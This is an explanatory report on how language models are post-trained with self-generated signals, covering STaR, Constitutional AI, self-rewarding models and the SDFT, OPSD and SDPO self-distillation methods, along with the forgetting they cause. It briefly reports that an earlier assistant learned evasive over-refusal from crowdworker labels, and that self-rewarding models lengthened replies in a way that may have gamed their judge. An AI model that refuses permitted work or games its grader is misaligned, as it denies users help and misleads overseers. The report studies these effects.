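# Self-generated training signals in language model post-training and the behaviours they keep or lose

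## How a language model can be trained on its own output

A self-generated training signal is a target or a score that a language model, or a copy of it, produces for the model's own further training. Traditionally, people provide these signals by writing example answers or ranking the model's attempts, which is slow and expensive. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that once a model nears human ability in a field, human feedback may no longer carry enough information to improve it. Training a model on its own output can work when something makes the signal better than the model's unaided answer, such as a check against a known solution, a written rule to judge by, or extra information given only to the copy that produces the signal.

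A language model starts out as a predictor of text. It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and it writes by picking a token, appending it to the text and predicting again. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts nearly all its probability on "Paris". Pre-training adjusts the model's internal weights until it predicts well across a very large amount of text. Post-training, the stage this report covers, is everything that comes afterwards. It turns the predictor into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests.

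### Imitation, reward and distillation

The simplest kind of post-training is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer supplies a question with a finished answer, and training raises the probability of each token in that answer. For "What is 5 + 2 × 3?" the answer might be "Multiply first: 2 × 3 = 6, and 5 + 6 = 11." SFT pushes the model towards these exact words, even though many other wordings would be just as good.

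Reinforcement learning leaves the wording to the model. The model writes a complete attempt, called a rollout, and receives a reward, say 1 for arriving at 11 and 0 for anything else. Much of the work on reasoning models uses a version called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model writes a group of rollouts for each question, 64 of them in the original experiments, and each reward r becomes an "advantage":

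A = (r − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the model makes four attempts and one is right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the right attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes every token of the right attempt more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely. If all four succeed or all four fail, each attempt gets 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. An older method, PPO, needs a second network to estimate the expected reward. Using the group average instead saves memory, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, but usually means sampling many more answers per question.

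A reward of this kind is a single number for a whole answer. *On-Policy Distillation* (Lu, 2025) points out that if the model replies 21, the reward shows that the attempt failed, but not whether the model added before multiplying or made an arithmetic mistake.

Distillation gives feedback at every token by training a student model to match the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to each possible next token. If a written answer begins with "Multiply", the teacher might assign 60% to "Multiply", 30% to "First" and the rest to other tokens, so the student also learns which alternatives would have been acceptable. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) reports a speech-recognition experiment with these "soft targets". With ordinary labels and only 3% of the training data, the model reached 44.5% accuracy on the test set. With the same 3% and soft targets from a model trained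 on all the data, it reached 57.0%, close to the 58.9% achieved with the full set.

To match two sets of probabilities, training needs a measure of how far apart they are, and the usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) · ln( P(a) / Q(a) ), summed over all possible tokens a

The KL divergence is zero when P and Q agree, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Its value depends on the order of P and Q. If the teacher splits its probability evenly between two tokens and the student gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.51 nats measured from the teacher's side ("forward" KL) and 0.37 nats from the student's side ("reverse" KL). Forward KL penalises the student for giving low probability to outputs that are likely under the teacher, and reverse KL for giving high probability to outputs that are unlikely under the teacher. The choice matters when the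 student cannot match the teacher exactly. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, give the example of a teacher whose probability has two separate peaks and a student that can form only one. Forward KL spreads the student's probability across both peaks, while reverse KL concentrates it on one and drops the other. As an example of the size of the divergence in real models, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, measured 1.26 nats between a 7-billion-parameter model and the same model after SFT on examples of tool use.

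### Whose text the model trains on

Training is on-policy when it uses text that the current model has just written, and off-policy when the text comes from anywhere else, including an earlier version of the same model. GRPO is on-policy, and SFT on human answers is off-policy. Lu compares on-policy reinforcement learning to playing chess and hearing only who won, and off-policy distillation to watching a grandmaster play from positions a beginner will seldom reach. A student trained only on a teacher's text gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. An early mistake leaves it continuing from text unlike any in its training, which makes another mistake more likely. Song and Zheng cite a classic result that, in the worst case, the total error grows with the square of the answer's length, so doubling the length can quadruple the error.

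On-policy distillation combines the two ideas. The student writes the answer, and the teacher grades every token of it. Using text from the current model also seems to matter more as training goes on. *DeepSeekMath* fine-tuned a small model on its own correct answers. At first, it made little difference whether the current model or the starting model had written them, but later in training the current model's answers worked clearly better.

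Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a model trains on something new. *DeepSeekMath* reports an example, though it comes from continued training on raw text rather than post-training. A 1.3-billion-parameter model initially solved 12.2% of the programming problems in the HumanEval test. It solved 25.0% after training on 400 billion tokens of code, but fell back to 12.2% after a further 150 billion tokens of mathematics. Training on code and mathematics together avoided the loss and gave a score of 29.3%, but this requires the old data, which a company adapting somebody else's model rarely has. Continual learning is the attempt to add tasks or facts one after another without such losses.

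An average score can hide forgetting, because a model that gets fifty questions wrong that it used to get right, and fifty others right that it used to get wrong, has the same score as before. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) therefore counts the questions that a model answers correctly before a stage of training but incorrectly after it.

### Answers the model wrote and a checker kept

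Methods that take their training signal from the model itself fall into three families, all in place by early 2024. One family filters the model's own answers. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) started with GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, and a set of questions that had known answers but no worked reasoning. Prompted with a few worked examples, the model wrote reasoning and an answer for every question, and a program kept the attempts whose final answer matched the known one. The researchers fine-tuned the original model on those attempts, used the improved model to write a new batch, and repeated the process until performance stopped improving.

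On its own, the loop stalls because questions the model never answers correctly never enter the training data. So the researchers gave the model the answer to each failed question as a hint and asked for reasoning that led to it. They then removed the hint from the training example, so that the model appeared to have reasoned without it. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the method scored 72.5%, compared with 73.0% for a fine-tuned model thirty times as large. On adding long numbers, it scored 89.5% after sixteen rounds, compared with 76.3% for training on answers without reasoning.

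The filter checks only the final answer, so bad reasoning that ends on the right option passes. With five options per question, some will pass by chance. Developers continued to use the approach despite this flaw. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reasoning model whose developers sampled its answers between two stages of reinforcement learning, kept the best and fine-tuned on them. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since revised, puts that training set at about 800,000 examples and reports that the developers mixed in material unrelated to reasoning to restore the model's general abilities.

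### Verdicts the model gives on its own answers

A second family of methods has the model judge replies on questions that have no answer key, such as whether a reply is harmful or unhelpful. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) gave prompts that invited harm to an assistant that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful. Asked how to get into a neighbour's wifi, it recommended an app. When the researchers told it to criticise its reply, it said that getting into the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. When they told it to rewrite the reply, it advised against doing so. They fine-tuned a model on such rewritten replies. In a further stage, the model compared pairs of replies against written principles, and the researchers used its choices to train a scoring model that supplied the reward for reinforcement learning.

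Bai and colleagues replaced tens of thousands of human labels for harmlessness with about ten principles, but still used human labels for helpfulness. Crowdworkers rated the resulting model at least as highly as one trained on human judgements of harm. Bai and colleagues also wanted to fix a problem that human labels had caused. Crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful prompts, so the company's earlier assistant had learned to avoid answering, sometimes for the rest of the conversation. A grader's preferences can therefore affect how a model refuses as well as whether it refuses.

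In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used one model to both write replies and judge them. The model, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, wrote four replies to each prompt and scored each out of five. The highest- and lowest-scoring replies formed a pair for direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one. Over successive versions of the model, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 9.94% to 20.44%. Its agreement with human rankings of pairs of replies also rose, from 78.7% to 81.7%.

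The average reply also more than doubled in length, which may itself have earned better ratings from the referee. Scores fell from 57.5 to 53.1 on a science exam, ARC-Challenge, and from 35.5 to 31.9 on a set of factual questions, while general knowledge held steady. The marking scheme gave points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise, but none for refusing a dangerous request or admitting doubt. Yuan and colleagues left safety testing to later work. A model that marks its own work can also reward its own mistakes. One successor, *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), has the model judge each step of its reasoning, because judging whole answers had done little to improve performance in mathematics.

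### Predictions of a copy that sees more

A good prompt often improves a model's behaviour, but only while the prompt is present. Context distillation trains the prompt's effect into the weights. The idea appeared in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), where the prompt was fourteen conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. On many but not all of the tests, the distilled model did about as well as the prompted one.

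Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022) turned this into a general method in *Learning by Distilling Context*. The teacher and student start as the same model. The teacher answers a task using detailed instructions, and the student learns to predict that answer from the task alone. In one experiment, training raised the student's score on a measure of overlap with reference answers from 9.0 to 34.7, closing about three quarters of the gap to the teacher's 43.4. The trained student also used an eleventh as many tokens as the teacher at inference.

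In another experiment, Snell and colleagues taught a model to associate code numbers with tasks, then reshuffled the numbers and trained it again. When each task came with its own type of text, the student scored 68% with the right number and 61% with the wrong one, because it had largely tied the task to the type of text and ignored the number. When they mixed the types of text across tasks, the student scored 70% with the right number and 16% with the wrong one. The teacher's instructions were no worse in the first version, but the training inputs let the student identify the task from the type of text alone.

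Here the teacher wrote the text, so the method was off-policy. In January 2026, three new methods, SDFT, OPSD and SDPO, had the student write the text and the better-informed copy grade each token. By October, *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) had the model invent the practice problems and their solutions too, with the risk that errors the model makes consistently may pass its own checks. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) lists Cursor's commercial coding model Composer 2.5 among the technique's users. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) names safety and alignment prompts as prime candidates for the technique, since they otherwise have to stay in the model's context throughout its use.

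### What a released model has to keep doing

Besides skill at the latest task, people who rely on a model expect it to refuse harmful requests, answer harmless ones, show uncertainty when it is uncertain, follow instructions and formats, vary its output and retain its earlier skills. These are its deployment behaviours. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) assembles tests for most of them from 28 existing benchmarks. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tests the ability to leave a question unanswered.

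| Behaviour | Usual test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests | Share refused |
| Answering harmless requests | Ordinary questions, such as school mathematics | Share answered |
| Showing uncertainty | Questions that have no answer or lack a needed fact; open-ended questions | Share on which the model abstains; frequency of hedging |
| Following instructions and formats | IFEval, whose instructions a program can check; questions that demand a fixed layout | Share of instructions met; share of outputs a program can read |
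| Varying its output | Many samples for the same problem | pass@k |
| Retaining earlier skills | General benchmarks such as MMLU-Pro (knowledge) and HumanEval (code) | Accuracy before and after training |

Some of these measures are rough. A school mathematics problem is an easy test of a model's willingness to answer. A harmless question that sounds dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer, would be a harder test. The score pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. A model that solves a problem one time in twenty will almost certainly solve it within 128 attempts, so the score drops if training has narrowed the model to a single wrong approach. It is a poor measure of variety in essays or conversations. Shenfeld and colleagues track earlier skills with the average of six benchmarks, so a gain in one ability can hide a loss in another.

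People can disagree about whether a model improves when it expresses more uncertainty. Thede and colleagues count it as forgetting when a model begins to refuse underspecified tasks it used to attempt. *AbstentionBench* gives credit for declining when a question cannot be answered. Both positions are reasonable for different users, but researchers need to look at the questions before they call a change in willingness to answer a loss. For models that reason at length before replying, researchers also count words in the reasoning that signal doubt or rechecking, such as "wait" and "maybe".

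Most of these behaviours come from earlier rounds of post-training, and the data for a new task usually contain no examples of them. A set of chemistry problems, for instance, has no requests for help with a burglary and no questions whose right answer is "I cannot tell from this". A model that solves the chemistry problems gets the same training score whether or not it would still refuse to help with a burglary, so a gain on the new task is no evidence about whether the model has kept its other behaviours.

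In the experiments of *AbstentionBench*, extra training in reasoning made models more accurate but worse at declining unanswerable questions. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) finds the same weakness by comparing seven reasoning models with versions that had only ordinary instruction training. The reasoning models wrote at least as much on questions they should have declined as on questions they could answer. Standard checks can miss such changes. When Thede and colleagues trained an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model on legal data, its scores for knowledge and for following instructions rose by less than one percent, while its performance across languages fell by 16.4%.

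Training a model on its own output may not fully avoid this problem. The model that supplies the targets already refuses, hedges and follows formats, but the targets show only what it does in the situation where it generates them. A copy that is given the solution, for example, has little reason to express doubt. It is therefore unclear whether this training preserves all of the model's deployment behaviours or only some of them.

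## How a better-informed copy of the model becomes its teacher

SDFT, OPSD and SDPO, the three self-distillation methods of January 2026, build on in-context learning, a language model's ability to do better at a task when its prompt contains useful information, with no change to its weights. A model that fails a programming problem may solve it once the prompt includes the error message from its first attempt. Like the earlier context distillation, the three methods train that improvement into the weights. Hübotter (2026), in *Rethinking Post-Training with Self-Distillation*, describes this as making in-context learning permanent.

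Distillation needs a teacher that predicts the next token better than the student does, and Hübotter names two ways to get one. The teacher can be a stronger model, as in ordinary on-policy distillation, or the same model with a different prompt, as in self-distillation. The rest of the algorithm is identical.

### One answer, two prompts

A training step has three parts:

1. The student receives the question alone and writes an answer.
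2. The same model receives a second prompt, which contains the question and the privileged context, followed by the student's answer. At each position in that answer, it produces a probability for every possible next token. This is the self-teacher.
3. Training adjusts the student's weights so that its own probabilities at each position move towards the self-teacher's.

The self-teacher makes predictions for the student's answer without writing one of its own. In OPSD, which Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) developed for mathematics in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, the self-teacher's prompt contains a problem, a reference solution and an instruction to write a fresh solution in the model's own way. The student's answer is placed where that fresh solution would have started, so one pass through the network gives the self-teacher's predictions for the whole answer. SDFT's prompt similarly contains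 a demonstration and a request for "a response of your own". Shenfeld and colleagues found that this wording was enough to stop the model from repeating the demonstration word for word.

To write this as a formula, let x be the question, c the privileged context and y the student's answer. At position t, the student gives token a the probability p(a), based on x and the part of y written so far. The self-teacher gives it q(a), based on the same text plus c. The loss adds up the distance between the two sets of probabilities over the answer:

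L = average over the student's answers of Σ D(p, q), summed over positions t

OPSD and SDPO also divide by the length of the answer. D can be the KL divergence in either direction or a mixture of the two. With reverse KL, which starts from the student's side, the gradient is:

∇L = −average over the student's answers of Σ Σ p(a) · A(a) · ∇ ln p(a), summed over positions t and tokens a

A(a) = ln( q(a) / p(a) )

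The term ∇ ln p(a) is the change in the weights that makes token a more likely. Training moves against the gradient of the loss, so a token becomes more likely when A(a) is high and less likely when it is low. This update has the form of a policy gradient in reinforcement learning, with A(a) in place of the advantage. Training holds the self-teacher's probabilities fixed during the step, so the student moves towards the self-teacher and not the reverse.

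The formula omits the effect that making a token more likely has on the text that follows it. A full gradient of the distance between complete answers would include this effect. Shenfeld and colleagues tried an estimator that includes it, found no measurable gain and kept the simpler version.

### One token, worked through

Hübotter gives the example of a model asked for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model writes `range(1, n + 1)`, and the user replies "Don't include n." Python's `range` stops just before its second number, so the correction is to replace "n + 1" with "n". Suppose, for simplicity, that "n+1" is a single token and that the probabilities at this position are as follows:

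| Next token | Student | Self-teacher | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "n+1" | 0.70 | 0.10 | −1.95 |
| "n" | 0.25 | 0.85 | +1.22 |
| Anything else | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |

The first advantage is ln(0.10 / 0.70) = −1.95. The reverse KL divergence at this position is the negative of the average advantage, weighted by the student's probabilities: 0.70 × 1.95 − 0.25 × 1.22 + 0.05 × 0 = 1.06 nats. At positions where the feedback makes no difference, such as the word "return", the two sets of probabilities are nearly equal and the advantages are close to zero.

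GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. If four attempts earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the successful one gets an advantage of 0.75 and the others get −0.25, before division by the standard deviation. The correct parts of a failed program therefore receive the same −0.25 as the mistakes. When every attempt fails, GRPO has no training signal, but the self-teacher can still use the error messages. Zhao and colleagues make the same comparison with STaR, which in their analysis amounts to a policy gradient with a reward of 1 for every token of a solution it keeps and 0 for every token of one it discards.

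GRPO's number is cruder, but it has the benefit of being based on running the program, while the −1.95 depends on how the model interprets a sentence. A model that misunderstood the feedback would produce equally precise advantages in the wrong direction.

The update is also a form of supervised learning, since the self-teacher supplies a target at every position. Its effect depends on which KL divergence the developer chooses. A network computes a raw score for each token, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information* (Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues, 2026) explains that with forward KL, training moves the logits in the direction of the self-teacher's probabilities minus the student's. In the example, this is −0.60 for "n+1", +0.60 for "n" and 0 for the rest. SFT on a correct answer would use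 a target of 1 for "n" and 0 for everything else, giving −0.70, +0.75 and −0.05. It would therefore also push down the other alternatives, which the self-teacher leaves unchanged.

### How SDFT, OPSD and SDPO differ

The three methods share this procedure but fill in its parts differently.

| | SDFT | OPSD | SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged context | A demonstration | A reference solution | Feedback, such as an error message, or a successful attempt at the same question |
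| Divergence | Reverse KL in the theory, forward KL in practice | Forward KL, with a cap | Reverse KL for coding with feedback; Jensen–Shannon for tasks without it |
| Self-teacher's weights | Moving average of the student's | Frozen at the start of training | Moving average of the student's |

SDFT and OPSD need a dataset of worked examples prepared in advance. SDPO collects its context during training, by running the student's programs or selecting a successful attempt. Hübotter also describes a version that learns from 14,000 real conversations, using the user's next message as context.

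Shenfeld and colleagues derive SDFT with reverse KL divergence but report that forward KL gave the best results. Zhao and colleagues also found that forward KL worked best for OPSD when they trained the 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, an open model family, and tested it on a 2025 mathematics competition. Accuracy rose from 36.7% to 43.9% after 50 steps with forward KL, compared with 37.5% for reverse KL and 36.9% for the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far teacher and student each lie from their average. The competition has only 30 problems, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

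One reason for the difference may be that reverse KL weights each token by how likely the student already is to write it, which makes it slow to teach something the student would almost never have written. In the example above, the two directions of KL push the logits almost equally, with reverse KL giving −0.62, +0.57 and +0.05. But if the student had given "n" a probability of only 0.01 and "n+1" 0.94, forward KL would push "n" up by 0.84 and reverse KL by about 0.07. The same weighting may also mean that reverse KL changes existing behaviour less, so the version that learns best is not necessarily the version that the theory describes.

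OPSD caps how much any single vocabulary entry can add to the loss at a position, so that most of the training signal doesn't come from style words such as "wait", "maybe" and "hmm". Zhao and colleagues found that, for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the average divergence was 0.85 nats on style words and 0.14 on mathematical words. Without the cap, accuracy collapsed during training. *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (Zhang, Chow and colleagues, 2026) reports that the cap is 0.05.

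The cap can remove useful training signal, because a term above it is constant and no longer affects the gradient. In the worked example, the forward KL term for "n" is 0.85 × 1.22 = 1.04, about twenty times the cap. The capped loss would no longer push the model towards "n", even though the user asked for that correction. Zhao and colleagues did not tune the cap's value.

Comparing all possible tokens also takes memory, since a vocabulary can contain over 100,000 entries. A version of OPSD that uses less memory compares only the token that the student actually wrote. In the example, the student would learn that "n+1" was a poor choice but not that "n" was a better one. Zhao and colleagues tested both versions with a four-billion-parameter model and eight attempts per problem. The full comparison scored 84.1% on one competition and 60.0% on another, while the single-token version scored 82.1%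 and 57.3%. SDPO compares the student's 20 or 100 most likely tokens and treats the rest as one.

A frozen self-teacher cannot benefit from what the student learns, while one that exactly copies the current student makes training unstable. Using a moving average of the student's weights is a compromise. After each step, the self-teacher's weights move a small fraction of the way towards the student's, between 1% and 5% in SDFT. At 1%, the starting weights lose half their influence after about 69 steps.

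### The reward implied by a demonstration

Reinforcement learning normally needs a reward, and a demonstration does not come with one. Shenfeld and colleagues show that the self-teacher can supply it. Their derivation begins with a standard problem: find a new version of the model, π, that earns a high reward r without moving far from the current version, π_k. The new version should maximise

average r(y, x) − β · KL( π ‖ π_k )

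where β sets the price of moving away. This second term is the link to continual learning, because it favours the smallest change that does the job. The problem has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π_k(y | x) · exp( r(y, x) / β ) / Z(x)

The best new model, π*, scales each of the old model's probabilities up or down according to the reward, then divides them by Z(x) so that they add up to 1. This follows from rewriting the quantity to be maximised as β ln Z(x) − β · KL( π ‖ π* ), which is largest when π equals π*.

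For instance, suppose β = 1 and a question has two possible answers, a bad one with reward 0 and a good one with reward 3. The current model gives the bad answer a probability of 90% and the good answer 10%. Multiplying the good answer's probability by e³, or about 20, and rescaling so that the two probabilities sum to 1 gives 31% for the bad answer and 69% for the good one.

The calculation also runs backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

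r(y, x) = β · [ ln π*(y | x) − ln π_k(y | x) ] + a constant for each question

In the example, ln(0.69 / 0.10) is 1.93 and ln(0.31 / 0.90) is −1.07. The difference is 3, the same as the original difference in reward. Anyone who knew the best next model could therefore work out the reward it maximises.

Nobody knows the best next model in advance, so the derivation assumes that the model, when shown a demonstration c, behaves approximately as the best next model would. Shenfeld and colleagues call this the in-context assumption.

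π*(y | x) ≈ π(y | x, c)

Substituting this into the previous formula, and dropping β and the constant because neither changes which answer is best, gives the implicit reward:

r(y, x, c) = ln π(y | x, c) − ln π_k(y | x)

An answer gets a positive reward if the demonstration makes it more likely and a negative one if the demonstration makes it less likely. If the student gives an answer a probability of 3% and the self-teacher gives it 30%, the reward is ln 10, or 2.3. Since the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the reward is a sum of per-token terms, ln( q(a) / p(a) ), which are the same advantages as before. Maximising this reward by policy gradient gives, on average, the same update as minimising the reverse KL divergence between student and self-teacher.

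The equivalence holds for the reverse KL divergence between complete answers, but the developers' implementation of SDFT uses forward KL, one position at a time. The derivation therefore explains why the method is reasonable but doesn't describe it exactly.

The implicit reward favours anything the context makes more likely, whether or not the answer is correct, safe or honest. If a demonstration leads the model to answer correctly and also more bluntly, it rewards both changes. The assumption therefore has to hold for all of the self-teacher's behaviour, not only its accuracy.

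### Testing the assumption

Shenfeld and colleagues split the in-context assumption into two conditions. The self-teacher should earn nearly the highest possible reward and stay about as close to the current model as the best next model would. They tested both conditions with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ToolAlpaca, a dataset in which a model reads a description of software tools and must call one of them correctly.

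The model solved 42% of the examples without a demonstration and 100% with the appropriate demonstration in its prompt. A model could reach that score by copying the demonstration, so the researchers read 50 of the self-teacher's reasoning traces and judged the reasoning valid in all of them. For the second condition, they measured the distance from the original model, which was 0.68 nats for the self-teacher, about half of SFT's 1.26 nats.

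The test supports the assumption for tasks of this kind, but they are a favourable case because a tool call is short, the answer is easy to check and the prompt contains a correct one. The second result is also weaker than the condition it is meant to support. It shows that the self-teacher stays closer to the original model than SFT does, but the best next model is unknown, so nobody can say whether 0.68 nats is close enough. Neither measurement covers refusals or expressions of doubt.

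Other experiments suggest that self-distillation can work even when the first condition fails. Hübotter reports that SDPO can learn to solve hard coding problems before any attempt at them has succeeded. The self-teacher never solved 15 of the 19 problems when asked to write solutions itself. To be useful, it only needed to recognise the tokens in the student's attempt that the feedback counted against.

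Radevski and colleagues tested whether the privileged context has to be correct. They took problems for which a 35-billion-parameter model had written both a right and a wrong solution, and used one or the other to train models with four billion parameters. On text problems, OPSD raised average accuracy by 1.95 points with either kind of solution. On problems with images, it gained 3.69 points with correct solutions and 2.98 with incorrect ones. SFT on the image problems gained 2.06 points from correct solutions and only 0.93 from incorrect ones. (On text problems, SFT gave erratic results, and correct solutions made the model worse.)

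To find out why, Radevski and colleagues compared the directions in which different contexts push the student. They used a score that is 1 when two updates point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. On image problems, the updates from two correct solutions scored 0.77, those from a correct and an incorrect solution scored 0.72, and those from a correct solution and a solution to a different problem scored 0.34. The wrong solutions were mostly sound until near the end, and the student's own text determined where the self-teacher gave feedback. SFT on wrong solutions, by contrast, trains the model to reproduce their mistakes.

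These wrong solutions came from problems that the larger model could sometimes solve, so most were probably near misses. Also, 69% of the student's answers hit the 1,024-token limit before stating a result, so a wrong final answer had little chance to do harm. The experiment does not show that self-distillation is safe with badly wrong or misleading context.

Radevski and colleagues show that the source of the context matters. When they replaced the larger model's solutions with the student's own correct ones, the gain fell to about one point. The self-teacher has the student's weights, but the text in its prompt often comes from a more capable system, which makes the training signal only partly self-generated. Shenfeld and colleagues, for example, used GPT-4o to write SDFT's chemistry demonstrations.

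Zhang and colleagues went further by removing the solution from the self-teacher's prompt. Qwen3 models can either reply directly or reason at length first, in "thinking mode". OPSD's student replies directly during training, while its self-teacher uses thinking mode, so the two differ even when they are given the same question. Zhang and colleagues trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model this way and tested it in thinking mode on 384 mathematics problems. It improved by 1.80 points with no solution in the self-teacher's prompt, by 1.67 with the answer to a different problem, and by 3.10 with a polished solution. The 1.30-point advantage of the polished solution over no solution was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the six kinds of context tested.

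Much of OPSD's gain in that experiment therefore came from the difference in mode. The effect varies by model. In SmolLM3-3B, another small open model, a complete reasoning trace added 2.0 points at the midpoint of the run, compared with training without one. The effect also depends on the text the student writes. When Zhang and colleagues had the student use thinking mode during training as well, both models got worse instead of better.

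Zhao and colleagues chose the mixed pairing partly because it produced the best results and the largest divergence between teacher and student on mathematical words. But *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) points out that a larger divergence does not necessarily make an update more useful.

Context matters more when the model lacks the information entirely, because a change of mode can't supply missing facts. Shenfeld and colleagues taught a model about natural disasters that happened after its training data ended. The trained model answered 89% of questions fully correctly when the self-teacher had seen an encyclopedia article and a worked answer, and 75% when the self-teacher had seen only the article.

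### What the training costs and requires

SFT trains on existing text, while SDFT has to generate a new answer for every example and then process it again with the longer prompt. Shenfeld and colleagues estimate that SDFT takes about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and roughly four times as long to train. They argue that this comparison overstates SDFT's disadvantage, because developers who use SFT often need a further round of training to restore abilities that SFT damaged.

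Self-distillation can take less compute than reinforcement learning. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, OPSD used one response of up to 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO used eight of up to 16,000 tokens each. OPSD could stop early because it did not need a final answer to get a training signal.

A more basic requirement is that the model be good at learning from context. When Shenfeld and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 on chemistry questions, SDFT scored below SFT at 3 billion parameters, four points above it at 7 billion and seven points above it at 14 billion. SDPO also did worse than GRPO on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. A weak model gains little from the extra information, so its self-teacher is little better than the model itself. Zhao and colleagues point out that the same applies to problems too hard for the model to follow even when it can see the solution.

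The method also has trouble with large changes in behaviour. Shenfeld and colleagues found it difficult to turn a model that answers directly into one that writes out its reasoning, because the student's own text contains few places where such reasoning would begin.

The student sometimes learns habits that make sense only with the teacher's extra context. After training on documents, SDFT's student would occasionally begin a reply with "Based on the text…" even though its prompt contained no text. Shenfeld and colleagues suppressed the habit by leaving the first few tokens of each answer out of the loss, which they describe as a heuristic fix. The same mismatch between the teacher's and student's prompts could also change how often the model expresses doubt, which would be harder to spot and would not be confined to the first few tokens.

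## What theory predicts will be kept and lost

The developers of self-distillation expect it to preserve a model's old skills because the student trains on text it has just written. They base this on research on reinforcement learning, where on-policy methods cause less forgetting than SFT. Hübotter applies the finding directly to self-distillation, and Shenfeld and colleagues cite it as a reason why SDFT's self-teacher should stay close to the current model. Self-distillation also uses on-policy text, but it replaces reinforcement learning's reward with the predictions of a better-informed copy of the model. Whether old skills survive depends on whether the on-policy text or the reward protects them, and researchers disagree about that.

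### Forgetting and distance from the starting model

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use. For each task they produced dozens of models with different settings, some by SFT and some by GRPO with no penalty for moving away from the original model. They compared models that did equally well on the new task. The GRPO models kept nearly all of their performance on six general benchmarks, while the SFT models lost more the better they became at the new task. In mathematics, even a small gain from SFT came with a sharp loss elsewhere. Larger models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, showed the same trade-off under SFT on the chemistry questions.

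Finding the cause took hundreds of training runs, so the researchers switched to a tiny network that classified handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The digit task was to tell odd from even, and any even label counted as correct for an even digit. At first, the network spread its probability over all the correct labels. One version of SFT then taught it to label every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, a large change the task didn't require.

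Across training methods, the KL divergence between the original and the trained network, measured on the new task, predicted forgetting closely. A curve fitted to it had an R² of 0.96, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Measures of how much the weights had changed reached only 0.34 to 0.58. For the language models, the fit with KL divergence was looser, at 0.71.

The researchers also identified the correct labels closest to the network's original predictions. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. SFT on answers from a model already trained with reinforcement learning matched reinforcement learning's results. In these experiments, the answers a model learned to give mattered more than the algorithm used to train it.

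Reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the original model because it starts from what the model already does. Suppose a model answers a question in one of four ways. It gives the right answer after checking its work with probability 0.30, the right answer directly with probability 0.10, and two different wrong answers with probabilities 0.36 and 0.24. Discarding the wrong answers leaves the two right ones in their original proportions, with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25. Of all the policies (sets of probabilities over answers) that always succeed, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the original. *RL's Razor* proves that reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 or 0 converges to the nearest successful policy that the model can represent. The proof needs mathematical conditions that neural networks do not generally meet, so it explains the tendency but does not guarantee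 that training will find the nearest policy.

### Why on-policy training forgets less

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, attribute the retention of existing abilities to training on on-policy text. They trained Llama and Qwen models with one to eight billion parameters on instruction-following, general knowledge or Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. For the eight-billion-parameter Llama, SFT on a larger model's answers raised accuracy on Countdown by 25.5 points and lowered the average score on other tasks by 36.4 points. GRPO raised accuracy on Countdown by 60.4 points with no loss on the other tasks. Removing GRPO's penalty for moving away from the starting model made little difference in most cases.

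The usual view of KL divergence, by contrast, predicts that reinforcement learning should forget more than SFT, because reinforcement learning corresponds to reverse KL, which tends to concentrate on one peak and drop the others, while SFT corresponds to forward KL. Chen and colleagues tested this with simple bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. A model with a single peak did forget slightly more under reverse KL: its overlap with the old curve fell by 0.70, compared with 0.64 under forward KL. When the model had two peaks, the overlap fell by 0.12 under forward KL, while reverse KL moved one peak toward the new task and left the other almost unchanged. They argue that language models are more like the model with two peaks. When they placed the new task further away, the model began to forget under reverse KL too.

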